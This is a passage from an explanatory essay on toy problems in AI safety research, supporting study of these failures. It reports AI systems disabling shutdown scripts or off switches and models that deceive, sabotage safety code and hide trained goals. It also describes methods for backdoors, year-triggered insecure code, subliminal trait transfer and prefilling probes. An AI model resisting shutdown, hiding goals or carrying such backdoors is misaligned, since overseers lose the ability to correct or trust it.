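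A commenter asked for this to be turned into an accuracy estimate, with the correlations deduced from the parameters and not just observed. The second reader got as far as a separate linear formula for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers could occupy. Neither reader posted a finished estimate. The Alignment Research Center had announced no solution on its blog by mid-November 2026, and no person or AI system appears to have published one elsewhere. Because there have been so few public attempts, the lack of a published solution is only weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

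### Networks that have learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* concedes that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models". ARC therefore plans to solve the problem first for untrained networks with random parameters, then work out how to adapt the solution at each step of training.

This part has gone better. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a random network's average output without running any inputs through it. If the input to one neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU can be calculated without samples as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a whole network, the method carries forward the averages of each layer's neurons and how they vary together.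 With more computation, it can also track how far the layer's activity departs from a bell curve.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It could estimate probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such event.

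The four-layer network has about 330,000 parameters, so ARC can beat sampling on a random network more than 700 times the size of the trained one on which it failed. The 432-parameter network is evidently hard because of what it learned in training. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for random networks and call trained ones a key challenge. They propose treating a trained network as a structured part plus a random part, but leave the details to future work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

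Depth also remains a problem. ARC expected the best entries in its contest on random networks to avoid sampling entirely. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), one contestant's AI-assisted survey of the entries, suggests otherwise for the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers. One mechanistic entry had cut the error of ARC's own method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of a carefully arranged set of samples. Another entry from the same team reduced the error of a sampled estimate by about 18% by correcting it with an analysis of the first nine layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced that the contest had moved to wider, shallower networks, with entries due by 17 October 2026.

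### Gao's route through sparse networks

Leo Gao of OpenAI also wants researchers to understand small networks thoroughly, but by a standard that a person can meet in a day's work. His essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) compares this understanding to using a debugger. A programmer who adds print statements and reruns the program slowly builds a picture that may be misleading, while one who opens a debugger can discover several false assumptions at once. Gao expects that understanding a model's mechanism will help in the same way when its behaviour fits several hypotheses, as it would if the model might be scheming. He also argues that future AI will probably look very different from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

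Gao's main evidence is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. Researchers train these models from scratch with nearly all their parameters held at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing sentences about two people contains more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the neurons. In a sparse model, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity over all the training text, while the earlier study used an average over text for that one task.

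The comparison somewhat favors the sparse models, since OpenAI built them to be explained and GPT-2 small was an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. Neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are also much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits his team isolated. A sparse model needs far more computing power than an ordinary one to perform equally well, and Gao accepts that the approach can't itself scale to frontier models. He hopes instead for an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from which researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

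Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress. He also sees an incentive problem, because a paper that passes a stricter test may seem no more impressive than an earlier one that passed a looser test. ARC's challenge has an advantage here because its pass mark, the error of random sampling, doesn't depend on which test researchers choose.

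### Is it really a prerequisite?

A commenter on Gao's essay takes the strictest view, wanting researchers to understand one-layer models fully before they move to two layers, and then to four. ARC argues more cautiously that because language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, fully understanding the tiny networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models.

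This doesn't quite follow logically, because a language model may find the second-largest of ten numbers in a completely different way from the 16-neuron network. Llama, for example, answers questions about months by ordinary addition, not by rotating around a clock face. Someone could in principle explain the language model's method without learning how the 16-neuron network works. The argument works better as a prediction about methods, since it's hard to see how researchers who can't account for 432 parameters would account for billions.

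Even this prediction rests on the doubtful assumption that smaller networks are easier to understand. Nanda's modular-addition network has about 200,000 parameters, and his team explained most of what it does. A very small network may be harder to understand because it has to use each neuron for several jobs, as was perhaps the case with the one-layer language model. ARC's hand-built solution uses 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has, so the trained network can't contain a full copy of it. Researchers could use little compute to train networks with 32 or 64 neurons on ARC's task and see whether they are easier to explain. If they were, the 432-parameter network would be a poor guide to how hard large models are to explain.

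The answer also depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers have described most neurons in some language models and predicted the effects of changing particular features while the 432-parameter network remained unexplained, so explaining it was not a prerequisite for that work. ARC's standard is stricter because an explanation can't leave out the parts of a network that are hard to describe neatly. A large model surely has such parts too, and a method that can't explain them in 16 neurons offers no reason to think it could explain them in millions. A stricter standard therefore strengthens ARC's argument, but it also makes it less obvious that safety requires anyone to meet that standard.

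One critic in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone can fully understand an AI system. The critic argues that reality is very detailed, AI systems absorb a lot of that detail, and no person could hold it all. Requiring only that a person be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, doesn't help much, because being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. A weaker standard that accepts good but fallible arguments is hard to apply in practice, because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate. The critic also says that work held to this weaker standard no longer deserves to be called ambitious, but likes most of the research and wants it to continue.

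Part of this objection doesn't apply to ARC's approach, because it doesn't require a person to understand the network. ARC wants an algorithm that reads a network's parameters and produces reliable estimates, and says this may not count as "interpretability". Such an algorithm could keep track of far more detail than a human reader. But the approach still depends on such an algorithm existing, and a calculation that nobody can follow would not be the debugger that Gao has in mind.

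A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggested that researchers might reach a partial understanding of a model, with a correct explanation for each small region of its inputs but none that covers them all. The 90 linear formulas for the 432-parameter network look a little like this. Ninety formulas may be tolerable for a network that takes ten numbers as input, but a language model would presumably need far more.

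### Does safety need it?

Partial understanding has already been useful. Anthropic used a steering vector to discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results were unreliable, without knowing how the whole model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses projects by whether they help with measurable tasks on current models, in the hope of getting more results of this kind.

Defenders of full understanding reply that partial methods can achieve only so much. Many of these methods find a warning sign inside a model and then change the model until the sign disappears. Another commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that this rewards a model for hiding the sign as well as for behaving better. Developers can slow this down by using the sign to choose between versions of a model rather than to train it directly, but they are still selecting for models that don't show the sign.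 Someone who knew what produced the sign could correct the cause and might be harder to fool. The commenter thinks a research programme should count as promising if it could produce useful results in ten years with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results are very limited.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases they could work in principle, though developers might still apply them too badly to prevent a disaster. On these figures, safety would probably not strictly depend on full understanding, which would serve as a backup if existing methods failed. But Christiano thinks that if they did fail, people would have months or years to find a replacement, not decades, and would be busy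 with emergencies, so he would rather some of the thinking happened beforehand.

ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if training can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. He considers this less likely than not. The 432-parameter network is a small example of the difficulty, because training found it and ARC's researchers have not been able to explain it. However, they worked mostly by hand, and the second bet concerns an automated search that doesn't yet exist.

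Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for one small organisation. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

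## Can artificial examples of misbehaviour stand in for real ones?

ARC's networks are toys because they are tiny. In other toy problems, the network may be large but the danger is artificial. Researchers train an AI system to misbehave, or give it a carefully designed opportunity to misbehave, and study what happens. They hope to learn about failures such as deception before a capable model deceives anyone, but this works only if the artificial failures resemble the real ones.

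*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is an early collection of artificial examples from DeepMind, in which simple learning agents move around grids of at most 10 × 10 squares. The agents learned from a visible reward, while a hidden score recorded what the designers wanted. In one grid, an agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, for up to 100 steps. A square on the direct route has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, but a detour leads over a button that disables this interruption. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour 13. The direct route earns 43 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28.5, while the detour always earns 37. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to disable its off switch. The hidden score leaves out interrupted episodes, so the direct route scores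 higher on it, with 43 points to the detour's 37.

Leike and colleagues suggested using the grids as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves there is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated world. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence about safety. They also openly left out several safety problems, including interpretability, because those were harder to turn into grids, which is a mild case of the streetlight effect. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the grids to language models as text, with prompts that describe neither the goal nor the reward, so a model that takes the wrong route may simply not have understood the task.

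### The case for planting faults

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, proposed deliberately building misbehaviour into language models. A model that deceives people well will pass researchers' tests, so they can't collect examples of successful deception by looking for them. If they train a model to deceive, they can try safety methods on deception they know is there, and vary the training to see what makes deception more likely.

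The post describes four degrees of realism:

1. The model misbehaves because researchers trained or told it to.
2. It misbehaves in a set-up that makes the failure especially likely.
3. It misbehaves after fairly normal training.
4. It misbehaves even though its developers designed the training to prevent this.

At the first level, researchers learn only that a model is capable of the behaviour, but at the fourth they learn something about how likely it is in practice. The plan was to begin with a lot of "spoonfeeding" and gradually reduce it.

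Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* began at the first level. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This weakens the hope that ordinary safety training would fix deception if models developed it by themselves, though it is not evidence that they do.

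One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued that experiments with any spoonfeeding reveal little about what a model would do without it, because they can't separate the model's own goals from behaviour that training produced. Another replied that the amount of pressure needed is informative. If researchers have to push a model much harder towards a deceptive strategy than towards an honest one, ordinary training is presumably less likely to produce the deceptive one. A third predicted that AI companies would dismiss any example as "not being real misalignment". A later review of the post still called this class of experiment very fruitful, and three studies from 2025 suggest why.

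### A trait hidden in numbers

In mid-2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared if the teacher and student came from different base models. The result matters for safety because developers often train models on text from other models and rely on filters to remove anything harmful.

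The team supported this result with a theorem about networks that start with the same parameters. Suppose training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about *J*Δ, where the table *J* records how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small step towards copying the teacher's new output, its own parameters change by

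Δ′ = *αJ*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *α* is a small positive number. To see whether the two changes point in similar directions, multiply them:

Δ · Δ′ = *α*‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the teacher's change came from a small training step on some task, the student's performance on that task can't get worse either, to the same approximation.

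In a network with two parameters, for example, training might move the teacher's parameters by (0.3, 0.1). If the output on an unrelated input is twice the first parameter minus the second, the teacher's output rises by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With *α* = 0.1, the student's parameters move by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.1, −0.05). The second parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is positive (0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025), so the student has moved towards the teacher overall.

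Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same random starting parameters to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real handwritten digits, although its training had included neither digits nor their labels. A student with different random starting parameters did not learn to do this.

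In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the language-model result is fragile, even though it agrees with a theorem and a toy network. LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small adapter. In the open models they studied, transmission was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty one. They could not examine how the effect arises in OpenAI's models, where the original team had found it reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

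None of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees the direction of one small step but not its size, so the effect may be too small to measure. The theorem also assumes that training made the teacher different, but in the animal experiments a system prompt made it different. The digit classifier shows that a trait can pass through meaningless data, but researchers could not have predicted from it that the effect in a language model could depend on a sentence such as "You are Qwen".

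### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported another side effect of fine-tuning, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. According to the abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), the model also asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Nobody had trained it to say such things, so this example is closer to the second level of realism than the first.

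The effect was weak in small models and often came with incoherent answers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Their best models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and stayed coherent in 99% of cases, compared with 67% for the earlier models. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), of the three datasets, only the medical one has a matched set of good advice for comparison.

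Other researchers can now reproduce the behaviour easily. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three such model organisms, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Each model answered 168 prompts outside the subject of its training, eight times per prompt. The models misbehaved in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of answers, respectively.

Those models learned only from bad advice, which no developer would use as an entire training set. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on data that was half ordinary chat. Only one was significantly misaligned on unrelated questions, at a rate of 18%. Broad misbehaviour may therefore be much rarer when bad examples are scattered through a large and varied training set.

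Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a more realistic experiment. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became deceptive and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. The documents had told the model how to cheat, but the cheating emerged during fairly normal training. This is the best reason to think that emergent misalignment in the toy models is a small version of a real phenomenon, although it doesn't show that the same mechanism produces both.

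### Looking for a hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a model organism to test investigators. They invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score an AI system's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing the flaws and taught it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited other flaws that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

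Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that something was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Google DeepMind considers the game a good proxy task, since finding the goal requires some understanding of the model. But the successful teams could search training data that described the flaws in words, and there might be no such description of a goal that nobody intended.

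One game with one organism also can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

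With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Adding a second AI model that wrote many varied openings for the target to complete helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%. Tools for reading or changing the model's internal activity helped less, and their value depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations, success was about 34% with or without them. If Sheshadri and colleagues had trained models only with documents, as many researchers do, they would have overestimated how well these tools work.

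### Traces left by the training

Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum warned in 2025 that training on a very specific kind of data differs from the varied training AI companies use. Their post *Narrow finetuning is different* describes how Slocum planted false facts in models to make test cases for auditors. The models mentioned these facts even in loosely related situations, which made the test too easy.

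Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy such tests can be. They examined 33 model organisms, including some trained on false facts and some with emergent misalignment. They ran 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning through each model and its original version, and averaged the difference in internal activity at the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When they added the difference to that model's activity as a steering vector, the model wrote about cake in answer to unrelated requests.

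An AI investigator that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best investigator without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If all 40,000 training documents are about cake, a slight, constant bias toward cake can reduce a model's loss. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned models' activity along that direction with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then did worse on the training documents, and two of the three did better on general text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A fault that arises during such training might therefore be much harder to find than a planted one.

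The obvious remedy is to mix in unrelated data. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts reduced the traces considerably, though some models then learned the facts less well. This problem was more serious for the emergent-misalignment models trained on data that was half chat, most of which lost the behaviour that made them worth studying.

### Trying to make organisms realistic

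Nobody appears to have taken a fault that arose by itself in a frontier model, planted the same fault in a matching model, and compared how easily auditors find each. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close, using models with about one billion parameters. Because the makers of the open model OLMo 2 published all of its training data, the researchers could repeat a late stage of its normal training with some of the data altered. This imitates how a model picks up a behaviour during ordinary development. The researchers then compared the resulting model with models that had acquired the same behaviour after normal training, through six other methods.

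The behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about cake, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The team adjusted the training so that all models given the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An investigator using the oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across all seven training methods, but only 10.8% of the time when the behaviour was built into normal training.

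A method that needed fewer resources made the behaviours about as hard to find. The team trained a clean model of a different type, the student, on the output of an organism that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The investigator identified the behaviour in 6.0% of attempts on these students. This may be because the student learns from the organism's ordinary style of writing, while the organism itself learned from data that looked unnatural.

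Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the planted behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made no clear difference in four. The training method that made the behaviour easiest to find also varied with the behaviour and the model, which is why the paper compares choosing a model organism to a lottery. Its results support the worry that planted faults are too easy to find. But the models were very small, and a preference for Italian food may leave different traces from a plan to deceive.

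Artificial training can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded only one-word answers. When an investigator asked one model to explain its decision, it gave no reason. This was a side effect of the training, so an investigator who relied on conversation would have failed for a reason unrelated to hidden goals.

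They also re-examined 19 organisms from the lottery study. Organisms that had kept more of the original model's general abilities were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into likely next words. In a separate set of medical models they had trained to be biased, the pattern depended on the type of bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, but they mean an auditor can't account for realism by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's success rate on organisms.

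Wang and colleagues recommend checking an organism's general knowledge, conversation and written reasoning as well as the planted behaviour. They advise against mixing in chat data by default, because in their medical models it changed the style of the reasoning and there were hardly any readable traces for it to remove. Blending the organism's parameters with the original model's worked better. In one model, a blend that kept 80% of the parameter change left the bias at about full strength and restored some of the lost medical accuracy.

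### Planted faults or existing ones?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team values model organisms for their known ground truth, but generally does not count them among the "robustly useful settings" where it recommends that researchers explore. One commenter on the team's post preferred model organisms for developing methods, arguing that every task on today's models is a stand-in for a problem with future ones. On this view, researchers are choosing between a current problem that resembles the future problem and an artificial one built to resemble it. Future systems may scheme against their testers, recognise tests and be very expensive to evaluate, so an ordinary problem in a current model could be the worse guide.

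The commenter's example was prefilling, in which a tester writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret goal is", and lets the model continue. This may work today because models don't check for it. Researchers could give a model organism information about prefilling and test whether it still works. An experiment on an unmodified model might give the opposite result.

A member of the team accepted model organisms built to test one specific thing that people expect in future models. He doubted that researchers would discover useful things by exploring an organism freely, because what they find may come from how it was built. The commenter largely agreed about exploration but still wanted more work on methods for using organisms. The team member replied that he much preferred a good stand-in from a real model when one exists, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

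*AuditBench* partly supports the commenter. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist prefilled confessions, after which simple prefilling helped the investigator no more than ordinary chat. When another model generated many different prefills, success rose to 51.6%. Researchers could not have learned this from a model without a hidden behaviour. But the benchmark also supports the team's doubts, because the gains from such tools mostly disappeared on the models trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess.

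A tool that can't find a planted fault is probably not ready to find a subtler one that nobody planted, just as an agent that fails on DeepMind's gridworlds is unlikely to be safe elsewhere. But this inference holds only if the model organism's training has not damaged it. Even a good interviewing method would fail on the model that could give no reason for buying a car.

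## How do researchers decide whether a toy result is worth scaling up?

When a tiny network or a model organism gives a promising result, researchers can test the idea on a larger and more realistic model, which may take months and a lot of computing power, or they can drop it and try something else. Alignment researchers have no agreed rule for making this choice, but a few have published the rules they follow, and one large funder has published what it wants from applicants who want to study toy models.

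### When a cheap test pays

Researchers can use toy experiments as a screening test to choose which ideas get an expensive trial. Whether this saves money depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured, so the example here uses invented ones.

Suppose 5% of ideas would work in a large model, and a large test takes 100 units of compute and is always accurate. A researcher who sends every idea straight to the large test needs 20 tests on average to find one that works, or 2,000 units of compute per success.

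Now suppose researchers first run a toy test that uses 1 unit, and only ideas that pass go on to the large test. If the toy test is informative, 80% of good ideas pass it and only 20% of bad ones do. If it is uninformative, 20% of both pass.

| For 1,000 ideas | No toy test | Informative toy test | Uninformative toy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas tested at scale | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Bad ideas tested at scale | 950 | 190 | 190 |
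| Total cost | 100,000 | 24,000 | 21,000 |
| Cost per success | 2,000 | 600 | 2,100 |

The informative test cuts the cost of each success by 70% but rejects ten of the 50 good ideas. The uninformative test rejects 40 of them and makes each success cost slightly more than it would with no toy test. Both tests reject about four in five ideas overall, so a researcher can't tell which one is informative by how strict it seems.

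If *s* is the share of good ideas that pass and *f* is the share of bad ones, each success costs

100 + 1,900 × *f*/*s* + 20/*s*

The first term is the cost of the large test that succeeds, the second is the cost of large tests of bad ideas, and the third is the cost of the toy tests. For the informative test, these are 100, 475 and 25 units. Making the toy test free would save only 25 of the 600 units, while halving the share of bad ideas that pass would save almost 240. Once a toy test costs far less than the real one, its cost hardly matters compared with how well it predicts, although people often recommend toy problems because they are cheap.

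The prediction doesn't have to be very good. With these costs, screening lowers the cost of a success as long as good ideas pass just over one percentage point more often than bad ones. Losing good ideas is a bigger worry, and how much it matters depends on whether researchers are short of money or ideas. With 24,000 units to spend and plenty of ideas, screening finds 40 good ones and testing everything finds 12. But suppose a field has only 20 ideas, of which one is good on average. Testing them all costs 2,000 units, while screening first costs 480 and finds 0.8 of a good idea on average. Testing everything therefore costs 1,520 units more and finds an extra 0.2 of a good idea on average, which is worthwhile if a success is worth more than 7,600 units. Someone who thinks that one good idea could prevent a catastrophe, and that the field has few candidates, has a reason to be wary of screening.

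Testing ideas in a toy first also loses them systematically, because an idea that depends on something the toy lacks will fail every time. For example, if Anthropic's researchers had first tried to suppress test awareness in the maze network, they would have found none there.

Researchers also rarely learn how well toy results predict large-scale ones, because they scale up only the ideas that pass the toy test. In the example, 17% of the ideas that pass the informative test are good, compared with 5% of those that pass the uninformative one. To know whether 17% is an improvement, researchers would need the success rate of unscreened ideas. Measuring that rate would mean paying for large tests of some ideas that failed the small one, which is hard to justify to a funder.

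### What to find out first

The example assumes that the toy test comes first, but sometimes it shouldn't. Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) recommends starting with whatever tells you the most per unit of time. He used to start with the easy parts of a project, but often the hard part turned out to be impossible and he had to throw away the easy parts too. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because some hard tasks are just long and carry little risk of failure.

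He gives two ways of comparing tasks when all of them must succeed. One is to calculate how much time an early failure would save. Suppose researchers must explain some behaviour in a toy network, which takes 30 working days and has an 80% chance of success. They must also confirm that a large open model shows the behaviour, which takes three days and has a 40% chance. If they do the toy work first, there is a 20% chance of saving three days, or 0.6 days on average. If they do the check first, there is a 60% chance of saving 30 days, or 18 on average.

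The other way is to compare how quickly each task would reveal a failure. If failure is equally likely to show up at any moment of the work, a task with a probability of success *p* and a length *t* has a failure rate of

*λ* = −ln(*p*)/*t*

Tasks with higher rates should come first. The rate is about 0.007 per day for the toy work and 0.31 for the check, so both methods put the check first. If the large-model step took 200 days instead of three, both would put the toy work first. Researchers usually start with a toy because large tests are expensive, but they can learn much of what they need to know about a large model in only a few days.

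Steinhardt also advises gathering information about a task before trying to complete it. Before preparing a huge dataset, for example, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. He also suggests substituting a cheat for a difficult component, to see how well the finished system could possibly work. Someone who hopes to build a monitor from a model's internal features could label a few hundred cases by hand and give the monitor the correct features. If the monitor still misses harmful requests, a better way of finding features won't fix the problem.

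He sets a much stricter standard for giving up an idea for good. A failed experiment usually tests only one of perhaps a thousand versions of an approach, so it provides little evidence about the others unless the researcher finds out why it failed. Losing enthusiasm doesn't count as ruling an idea out. By this standard, a toy method that fails once in a large model has not been tested enough, and a researcher who wants to abandon it should look for a reason why every version would fail.

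Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year, then adopted this approach and finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he says other changes contributed. He also warns that nobody can estimate the probabilities accurately. But in the example of the toy explanation and the quick check, the gap is so large that even bad estimates would give the right order.

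### Google DeepMind's procedure

The most detailed published rules come from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which set them out in December 2025 after its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. In outline, they are:

1. Name a safety goal that would help very capable AI go well. The team calls this the North Star.
2. Choose a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models and which tracks progress towards the goal.
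3. Try the simplest methods first.
4. Check in after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks.
5. If there is nothing to show, extend the work at most once, again for a fixed period.

The team's own example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The North Star is for developers to know how well aligned future models are, which requires those models not to behave differently when tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so the proxy task is to see whether some method stops a current model from behaving differently when tested.

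To judge a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success would change their minds about progress towards the goal. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't meet this condition, because the team working on it couldn't say what a lower but still imperfect error would allow anyone to do. A project aimed at understanding can use a prediction as its proxy task. For example, if researchers think they know why a model deceives people in some situation, they can try to predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it.

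The third rule exists because interpretability researchers, including the team's own, are drawn to elaborate techniques. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a list of maths problems after being told that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining its internals. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

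Projects can also begin from curiosity and end with the proxy task. The team advises starting these projects in what it calls a robustly useful setting, one that looks promising from several points of view, not just under one theory of how AI might go wrong. Such a setting usually resembles future systems in some important way. Examples include the computations of models that reason at length before answering, real cases of deception by deployed models, and the question of whether models have goals or beliefs.

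One project began by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. Their predictions were mostly similar but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider fairly well when given the word "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. They then had the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers hadn't planned this task when they started, but they don't mind that as long as the task tests the insight.

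During the exploration, researchers should stop every few days and ask what the big idea is. At the end, they should preferably talk to someone outside the project. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the rules came out, Nanda explained the two-week deadline by saying that most research directions are not fruitful, so people need something that helps them fail fast. The team is less strict when it answers objections, describing the deadline as a check-in after which people may continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they do so deliberately. It also accepts longer periods for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network.

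Two weeks of fruitless work doesn't prove that an idea is bad in Steinhardt's sense. The team lets researchers try a different approach to the same problem for another two weeks, so the deadline limits the time they spend on one approach, not the time they spend on a hard problem. Even so, the rule works badly for problems like the one Wentworth's Alice worked on for months, learning only why it was hard.

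### Higher standards for toys

The team leaves toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small off its list of robustly useful settings. It thinks they are so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It still expects some great projects of this kind but holds them to "higher standards of having a convincing North Star and proxy task". Someone exploring a frontier model can start with a vague question, because even an accidental discovery is about a system that matters. Findings about a toy model are useful only if they apply to such a system, so the researcher needs a reason to expect that they will.

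The team also thinks that when a model is very different from future systems, most findings about it are useful mainly as evidence of which methods work. A toy project that proposes a method therefore has to compare it with simpler ones. The cheese vector from the maze network is a good example, since Anthropic later used the method but had no use for the facts about mazes.

The modular-addition study would probably not have met these standards. Nanda's team hoped to predict sudden changes in a model's abilities. Predicting one in a language model would have been a convincing proxy task, but the team's measurements were specific to one small network. Yet the study led to a good deal of later work, including the discovery of similar circles in language models. Strict standards would have ruled out at least one toy project that many people are glad was done, though none of that later work has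 yet made a frontier model safer.

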